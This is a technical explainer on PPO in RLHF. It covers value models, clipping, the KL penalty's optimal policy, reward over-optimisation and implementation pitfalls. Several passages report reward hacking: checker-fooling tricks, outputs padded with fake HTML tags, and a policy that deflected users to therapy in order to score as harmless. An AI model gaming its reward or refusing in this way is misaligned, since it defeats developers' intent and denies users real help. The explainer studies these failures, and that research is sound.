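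This error tends to cancel out across many samples, because the prediction before a token is the same whichever token the policy draws. An overestimate lowers the advantages of all the alternatives equally, which adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient. An error in the predictions after a token is more serious, because it can differ between alternatives. If the value model overestimates responses that begin with "Certainly" and underestimates those that begin with "No", PPO will push the policy towards "Certainly" regardless of the scores, until training corrects the value model.

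Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how often value models get such comparisons wrong. They trained language models on math problems with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted the correct answers. The results below are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems.

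When the policy proposed five next steps from the same point, the value model picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. It also often rated bad positions as good and good ones as bad. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose gradually to 65%.

These value models looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns across the tasks. The discrepancy probably arises because problems differ greatly in difficulty, while most individual steps barely change the chance of success. PPO needs a value model that can tell which of two next steps is better, but a model can explain much of the variance just by predicting lower returns for hard problems.

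To find out whether these errors mattered, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value model with direct estimates and left the rest of PPO unchanged. At each step of a solution, their method has the policy generate nine continuations and averages the results. Each round of training took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less total time, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for ordinary PPO. This is good evidence that poor value estimates held PPO back on these problems, but weaker evidence about RLHF, where responses are often shorter and the score comes from a reward model instead of a check of the answer.

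*SPPO* (2026) reports a related problem in long reasoning, which it calls the "Tail Effect". The value model's predictions for correct and incorrect solutions diverged only near the end, so an early mistake went largely unpenalised and credit depended more on a token's position than on its contribution. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that prediction errors grew as solutions went on. Both findings can hold because the chance of success early in a solution is often still close to the average for the problem, so a value model can make small errors there even if it distinguishes poorly between good and bad steps.

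Researchers are still trying to improve value models. A standard value model predicts the value at each token independently, and *TPPO* (2026) replaces this with a running total that each token raises or lowers. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the value model generates reasoning text before it gives an estimate.

### Clipped updates

After the first update on a batch, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

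$$\rho_t=\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

If the new policy would choose a token 1.3 times as often as the old one, the token counts 1.3 times as much. An exact correction would also include the ratios of all the earlier tokens, because the new policy may be more likely or less likely than the old one to reach that point in the text. PPO leaves these ratios out, which is reasonable only while the two policies stay close.

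At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is the same as in the plain policy-gradient formula. If PPO simply kept increasing $\rho_t A_t$, however, it could raise a token's probability a long way on the evidence of one response. The clipped objective, which PPO maximises, limits this:

$$L^{\text{clip}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big)$$

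The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues tried $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on their robot tasks and got the best results with 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the second token in the example had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and the first few updates raise this to 0.26. The ratio is now 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.372 = 0.484 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.372 = 0.446. The objective takes the smaller one, 0.446. Raising the token's probability further would not change this value, so its gradient is zero and the token does not affect the policy's weights while its ratio stays above 1.2.

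With an advantage of −0.372, the same change in probability would be in the wrong direction. The unclipped term would be −0.483 and the clipped term −0.446. PPO uses the smaller of the two, the unclipped term, which still depends on the probability, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. The table also shows the case where the probability falls to 0.14, a ratio of 0.7.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
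|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.372 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.483 | **0.446** | None |
| +0.372 | 0.14 | 0.7 | **0.260** | 0.297 | Raises the probability |
| −0.372 | 0.26 | 1.3 | **−0.483** | −0.446 | Lowers the probability |
| −0.372 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.260 | **−0.297** | None |

The objective uses the number in bold. Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved past the limit in the direction set by the advantage's sign. All tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one token may move another's probability in the wrong direction. If the objective used the clipped term alone, PPO could not correct a token whose probability had moved past the limit in the wrong direction.

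The ratio can move past the clipping limit, even for a single token. In the example it had already reached 1.3, and nothing in the objective pulls it back to 1.2. Updates for other tokens can push it further. *EPIC* (2026) gives a simple case with two actions that each start at a probability of 0.5. Once one falls below 0.4 and the other rises above 0.6, both can be past their limits and have no gradient, but the KL divergence between the old and new policies can still grow without bound. It is 1.61 when the probabilities reach 0.01 and 0.99. For small changes, *EPIC* shows that a ratio limit of $\epsilon$ corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly $\epsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 when $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

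The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed when a token is very rare or very common. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping restrains rare tokens too much and common ones too little. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, far outside the range, although only a thousandth of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves almost a fifth of the probability to other tokens, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the range. Lambert points out that clipping can slow the learning of an important reasoning step that begins with a token the model rarely chooses, because it can cut off that token's gradient after a small increase in probability.

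### Clipping and the KL penalty do different jobs

Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the fixed reference model. Overlapping terms make the two easy to confuse. The original PPO paper also tested a KL penalty in place of clipping, but that penalty measured the distance from the policy that generated the latest samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the penalty against the reference model "the trust region of RLHF", though in the PPO literature "trust region" usually means a limit on each update. Hugging Face's guide describes the penalty's strength as depending on the distance from "the previous policy", but the formula in Ziegler and colleagues' paper uses the distance from the original language model.

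The second token shows the difference. Its log-ratio was −0.1 when the policy gave it a probability of 0.20, so the reference model's probability was about 0.22. Raising the policy's probability to 0.26 puts it 30% above the sampling policy's, past the clipping limit, but only 18% above the reference model's. This increase doesn't change the KL penalty for the current batch, because the software calculated the rewards before the updates began. If the policy generates the same token at the same point in the next batch, the log-ratio will be 0.16 and the penalty 0.016.

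Suppose the token keeps earning a positive advantage and its probability rises by 20% in each of five batches, from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.50. Clipping never stops the rise, because each new batch resets the ratio to 1. But the token is now more than twice as likely as under the reference model, and the penalty has grown to 0.081. The policy can still keep moving away from the reference model as long as the increase in the reward model's score exceeds the penalty.

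Either restraint can be inactive. In the first batch the KL penalty is zero, so only clipping and the learning rate limit how far the model moves. If the software makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 when PPO computes the gradient, so clipping does nothing. Lambert writes that one update per batch is common with language models, though not universal. Tülu 3 used four passes per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and one for the 405-billion-parameter model.

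Clipping may rarely apply, even with several passes. When Hugging Face reran OpenAI's 2019 code, the ratios after two passes ranged from 0.74 to 1.23, and clipping affected about 0.5% of them. Lambert therefore considers PPO's limit on each update less important for fine-tuning language models than for training agents from scratch, which have no useful reference model to stay close to.

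## What the KL penalty makes training aim for, and what happens when reward is pushed too far

The reward and the KL penalty together determine the policy PPO would reach if optimization worked perfectly, and this policy has an exact formula.

### The policy with the highest penalised reward

For a prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, summed over all possible responses $y$:

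$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the second logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

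$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from the mid-2000s.

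The ideal policy gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose response A has a reference probability of 1% and a reward of 1, while response B has a reference probability of 99% and a reward of 0. The last column of the table shows the result for a much rarer response that also has a reward of 1, when all other responses have a reward of 0.

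| $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ | A, starting at 1% | A response starting at $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | $2.7\times10^{-12}$ |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | $7.4\times10^{-12}$ |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | $2.2\times10^{-8}$ |

Moving all the probability to A would give a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty would be 2.3, which is more than the most the reward could increase. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 0.46, which is less than the increase in reward, so the move is worthwhile.

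*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the same formula to find when a rare response overtakes a common one. The rare response's reward advantage divided by $\beta$ must exceed the logarithm of the common response's initial odds against it. A overtakes B once $\beta$ falls below 0.22, while the response at $10^{-12}$ needs a $\beta$ below 0.036. Near the threshold, A's probability is sensitive to $\beta$, rising from 22% at $\beta=0.3$ to 89% at $\beta=0.15$.

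Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Doubling every score has the same effect on that policy as halving $\beta$, so how strongly a given $\beta$ limits the policy's drift from the reference model depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

Responses with equal rewards also keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time and fools the checker with a trick 2% of the time, and both earn full reward. The ideal policy will still produce five correct solutions for every trick, whatever the value of $\beta$. The trick is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ratio stays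 the same and concludes that a KL penalty cannot remove a hack that scores as well as a correct solution.

### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of A to B are 1 to 99. At $\beta=0.5$, the evidence multiplies them by 7.4, giving 7.4 to 99. Unlike with ordinary evidence, developers choose how strong this evidence is by setting $\beta$.

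This view explains why the objective needs a penalty even if the reward is perfect. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Even if the reward function ranked every poem correctly, the model would write only the top-ranked one. The penalty lets good but slightly lower-scoring poems keep some of their probability.

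Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They write that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to degenerate text, and that a related method, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. The claim about degenerate text has weakened since 2022, because developers have trained strong reasoning models with no KL penalty. Their distinction between two kinds of failure has held up better. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training can fail to reach it.

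A policy can be close to the target by this measure and still be less varied. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is an average over the policy's own responses, so it only weakly penalizes the policy for never producing some good responses. If the target is split evenly between two kinds of answer and the policy gives only one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, while the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, is infinite. Lambert describes RLHF's direction as mode seeking, because it allows a policy to concentrate on one good kind of response and ignore others.

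### Where real training departs from the formula

PPO can make a very rare response common, even though the ideal policy only reweights what the reference model can produce. Small changes to individual tokens compound over a long response. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 87%, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Raising each token's probability to 99% is a relative increase of only 14%, inside the usual clipping range, but it raises the probability of the response to 13%.

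Almost any particular long response is this improbable, so the last column of the table is more meaningful when read as the total probability of a kind of response, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. Li and Liu make the related point that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so a probability above zero is little evidence that the model can produce a sequence in practice.

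The penalty can also be too weak to matter. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set its coefficient to 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". At that setting, the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, for each additional point of reward, so it would produce almost only the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were to begin with. Their policies stayed much closer to the starting point because training stopped long before reaching this optimum.

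Rare responses are slow to learn. In the two-response example, let $p$ be A's current probability and $z$ its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The gradient with respect to A's raw score is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,1-\beta\,(z-z_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

At the start $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely. For a response with probability $10^{-12}$, it is about $10^{-12}$. PPO also learns only from responses it samples, and two million samples would have about a two-in-a-million chance of including that one. The policy could still learn to produce it in stages, if training rewarded likelier responses that shared some of its features.

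The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so both nearly vanish when $p$ is close to 1. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that a model allowed to decline to answer can therefore get stuck declining almost every time, even when the ideal policy would answer more often.

### Reward and the square root of KL

During Anthropic's training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering small changes to the policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two responses, which earn rewards of 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the better response to 60% adds 0.1 to the expected reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% adds 0.2 but gives a divergence of 0.082. Doubling the gain roughly quadruples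 the divergence, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their Bayesian view did not explain this relationship. The closed-form solution does produce it if the reference model's response scores follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, weighting the response probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and gives a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so doubling a gain of any size takes four times the divergence.

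A policy's reward score can rise without its responses improving. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on the first model's scores and used the second to check the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second fell behind, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The test can miss errors that both models share.

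One of Anthropic's earlier policies exploited its reward by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, so training had pushed the harmlessness reward too far and the helpfulness reward not far enough.

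Stiennon and colleagues had already tested for this problem by training summarization policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asking human labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved at first. With further optimization, labelers liked them less and less, even as the reward model's predicted preference for them rose. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

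### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score a policy trains on keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Tracking this with human labellers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

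"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the distribution of responses people see. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is approximately $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

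With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ determines how fast the score rises at first, and $b$ determines how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and loses all its gains at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope grows without limit.

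PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the gold score and to reach over-optimisation. The closed-form policy has the highest possible proxy score for its KL divergence, so this is evidence that PPO runs fall well short of that optimum. Some of the divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

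Larger reward models delayed over-optimisation. In the PPO runs, a single value of $a$ could be used for every reward model size, while $b$ fell steadily as size increased. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely did better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

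### Why the true score turns down

Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and that the true score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects for positive errors as much as for quality, so the true score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises.

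The true quality of the responses falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

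Rare but very large reward model errors are even harder to contain. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.1% increases the expected score by 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that KL regularisation does not mitigate errors of this kind, known as heavy-tailed errors.

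How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having normally distributed true rewards. They prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing a larger divergence stops helping once it exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Data has steeply diminishing returns as well. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which increases the gain by about 41%.

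Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They used best-of-$n$ and a sample-based approximation of the closed-form policy, and did not train any policies with PPO.

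Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### When a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty because they found no benefit from it. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between the apparent and the real gain. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warned that these results might be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

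Later experiments suggest that the answer depends largely on the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The table's first three rows give win rates against reference responses in general instruction-following, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

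| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
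| Automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped whenever a neural network supplied the reward. Without it, training against the judge led to answers full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores even though the judge had been given the correct answer. With an automatic check, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement. A check of the final answer stays mostly accurate as the policy changes, unlike a learned reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference model.

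Other studies broadly fit this pattern. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty from GRPO-type training on math made only a small difference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a successful large-scale run of PPO itself with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained models to operate graphical interfaces, where automatic checks can verify only some of the correct actions. Training rewards were nearly the same with and without a small penalty, but evaluation performance got worse without it.

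However, a KL penalty does not always make up for a poor reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, using four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) based the reward on the model's own confidence, and a penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it.

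Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses these resets in long training runs on reasoning tasks, so the penalty can stabilise training without holding the policy near its starting point. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning.

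Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate in summarization from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that no single weaker penalty matched this. In the closed-form solution, however, each reset multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so training to the optimum $i$ times should give the same policy as training once with a penalty of $\beta/i$. They attribute the difference to the path training takes, because continuing after the reward levels off moves the policy to regions where small changes affect the score less and the reward model is more accurate. Penalising large gradients directly, which has a similar effect, beat the KL penalty in every row of the table.

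Improving the reward model can also help more than tuning the KL penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained policies with PPO and periodically retrained the reward model to suit the responses the current policy was producing. Choosing the best $\beta$ improved ordinary PPO's gold score, but the runs with the retrained reward model scored higher at a smaller KL divergence.

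## Running PPO stably, and the parts later methods removed

A correct implementation of the PPO loop can still ruin the model it trains. When Hugging Face rebuilt OpenAI's code, it matched the 2019 results on the style tasks but found its summarization runs brittle. A second Hugging Face project reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work in 2024, using Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and listed more than 20 implementation details that were mostly in earlier papers' code but not their text.

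### Starting the value model

If the value model starts with poor predictions, the policy first trains on advantages that are mostly noise. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the value model's output layer started with all its weights at zero, so it predicted a reward of 0 everywhere, and every response with a positive score looked better than expected. For summarization, OpenAI started the value model from the reward model instead. Hugging Face did the same because it improves the first gradients.

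Zheng and colleagues found that starting the value model from the reward model or from the SFT model made little difference to the final results, though the runs differed early on. Training the value model alone for a while before updating the policy helped more, and they recommend this in place of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. The policy's starting point mattered far more. When they skipped SFT and ran PPO on the pretrained model, its ability to write language deteriorated badly.

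### Keeping rewards and advantages on one scale

Reward models use different score scales, and the scores drift as the policy improves. Most PPO programs therefore "whiten" the advantages, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the three advantages in the earlier example, 0.433, 0.372 and 0.170, made up a whole batch, they would become 0.96, 0.42 and −1.38. PPO would then make the last token less likely, even though its original advantage was positive. A real batch contains hundreds of responses, so whitening mainly changes the sign for tokens that were only slightly better than expected.

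OpenAI's 2019 code also whitened the rewards, then added their average back. Hugging Face found that this whitening made the summaries shorter, possibly because it can give a negative reward to every token before the last, which favours stopping early. Suppose every summary in a batch has 50 tokens and a score of 2, with no KL penalty. The per-token rewards are 49 zeros and a 2, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Whitening turns each zero into about −0.10 and the 2 into about 7.

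Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation did not stabilise training by itself. Normalising the rewards and clipping extreme values helped, but with a limit of 0.3 standard deviations the warning signs still rose slowly, and the researchers concluded that a longer run would have collapsed too.

How much these steps matter depends on the task. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a reward of 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 responses and no advantage normalisation cut this to 18.0%. Adding normalisation brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the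 policy, as a running average of its weights, raised it to 44.4%. For dialogue, the same three changes raised a separate reward model's score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Rewards of 10 or 0 on hard problems probably explain much of the difference, because a few lucky successes in a small batch can dominate the update.

### Steering the KL penalty

The right KL coefficient $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward and is hard to guess in advance. OpenAI's 2019 code chose a target distance instead and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch to stay near it:

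$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left[1+\frac{n}{10{,}000}\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{6}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses in the batch, 6 is the target KL divergence for the style tasks, and $\beta$ starts at 0.15. With 1,024 responses per batch, a divergence above 7.2 raises $\beta$ by about 2%, so doubling it takes about 34 such batches. This slow adjustment keeps one unusual batch from changing the penalty much.

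Many later programs keep $\beta$ fixed. Xu and colleagues tried four values for dialogue. The separate reward model's score was 0.705 with no penalty, about 0.72 at 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.629 at 0.2. Zheng and colleagues found a penalty of 0.05 critical for long runs, whereas Anthropic had seen little effect from a much weaker penalty.

Computing the penalty also requires correct probabilities. Developers often sample at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the raw token scores by 0.7 before the softmax. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% then come up about 64% and 36% of the time. If the training code omits the division, the probabilities it records differ from those used for sampling. In an informal test by Hugging Face, this made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and worsened the results.

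### Responses that never end

The summarization reward model learned to score a response only at its end-of-sequence token. Its outputs at other positions are meaningless, and in Hugging Face's runs they were almost always negative. A response that reaches the length limit without that token therefore has no valid score.

OpenAI gave responses that lacked a proper ending a fixed score of −1. In the 2019 style tasks, this rule applied to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. The fixed score usually discourages rambling, but it is a penalty only if finished responses tend to score above −1. In one example from Hugging Face, a finished summary from the SFT model scored −3.4, so running on without an ending would have scored higher.

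Some models fail to stop generating text because of a mistake in SFT. Software pads short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length, and the loss excludes the padding tokens. Many programs use the end token as padding, so the loss also excludes the real end token, and the model never learns to produce it.

### Small learning rates and a hidden difference in Adam

The policy generates its own training data, so an update that is too large also degrades the next batch. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of $9.5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-7}$ for the policy during PPO, which is 19 times smaller. Their value model's learning rate was about three times the policy's.

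The step size depends on the optimizer as well as the learning rate. Nearly all these programs use Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant. Hugging Face found that PyTorch and TensorFlow apply this constant differently. With the usual settings, its effect at the first step is about 32 times smaller in PyTorch, so early updates are larger there than in TensorFlow with the same settings.

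With PyTorch's Adam, two passes over OpenAI's recorded responses produced probability ratios from 0.40 to 1.81, compared with 0.74 to 1.23 for the original TensorFlow code. Clipping applied 4.4 times as often, and the KL divergence between the old and new policies was about six times as large. The smallest GPT-2 trained about equally well with either implementation, but the largest version's divergence from the reference model spiked with PyTorch's Adam, reaching 17.5 in one run.

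### Probability ratios and numerical precision

Before the first update on a batch, every ratio should be exactly 1. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, breaks this because the same weights then give slightly different probabilities each time. Hugging Face therefore turned it off in both reproductions.

Number formats can cause the same problem. Many programs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven bits for the fraction. Near −5, a typical log-probability for an unlikely token, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart. The token's probability can then change only in steps of about 3%, which may be larger than the change from a real update.

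*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) reports probability ratios above a million in the first steps of training models with fewer than 200 million parameters in bfloat16. Switching the PPO stage to 32-bit numbers removed the problem. A ratio of a million requires a difference of 13.8 in log-probability, which is too large to come from rounding the final log-probabilities alone, so larger errors must have come from elsewhere in the computation.

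They report two other failures. In the first, the program generated responses, scored them and calculated a loss without reporting an error, but the policy never changed. Their models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and some versions of the software marked these matrices as untrainable when PPO began. They fixed this by merging the trained matrices into the model and attaching new ones. In the second, a few extreme rewards dominated the updates, and the policy collapsed into incoherent text. To counter this, they limited the whitened rewards to between −3 and 3, skipped any minibatch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the last good weights if any became infinite or undefined.

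With these safeguards, all 15 of Haque and colleagues' combinations of model and text finished training, but the reward model's score improved significantly in only three and fell significantly in one. The 70-million-parameter model used to test the safeguards gained nothing from PPO even with all of them, so that test is evidence that they improve stability but not that they improve quality. Haque and colleagues also propose that PPO helps small models only when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20, meaning roughly that the model is as uncertain as if choosing among fewer than 20 equally likely tokens. Every run that gained more than 0.2 met this condition, but so did three runs on news articles that did not improve.

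### When sampling and training use different engines

Large training systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The two can compute different probabilities from the same weights because they add numbers in a different order or store them with different precision. PPO then updates a policy slightly different from the one that generated the responses.

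The earlier yes-or-no example shows how this can bias training. If both answers earn a reward of 1 and the two programs agree that "yes" has a probability of 0.60, the gradients average to zero. If the sampling program instead draws "yes" 62% of the time while the training program still assigns it 0.60, they average to 0.02, so training keeps raising the probability of "yes" even though the reward favors neither answer.

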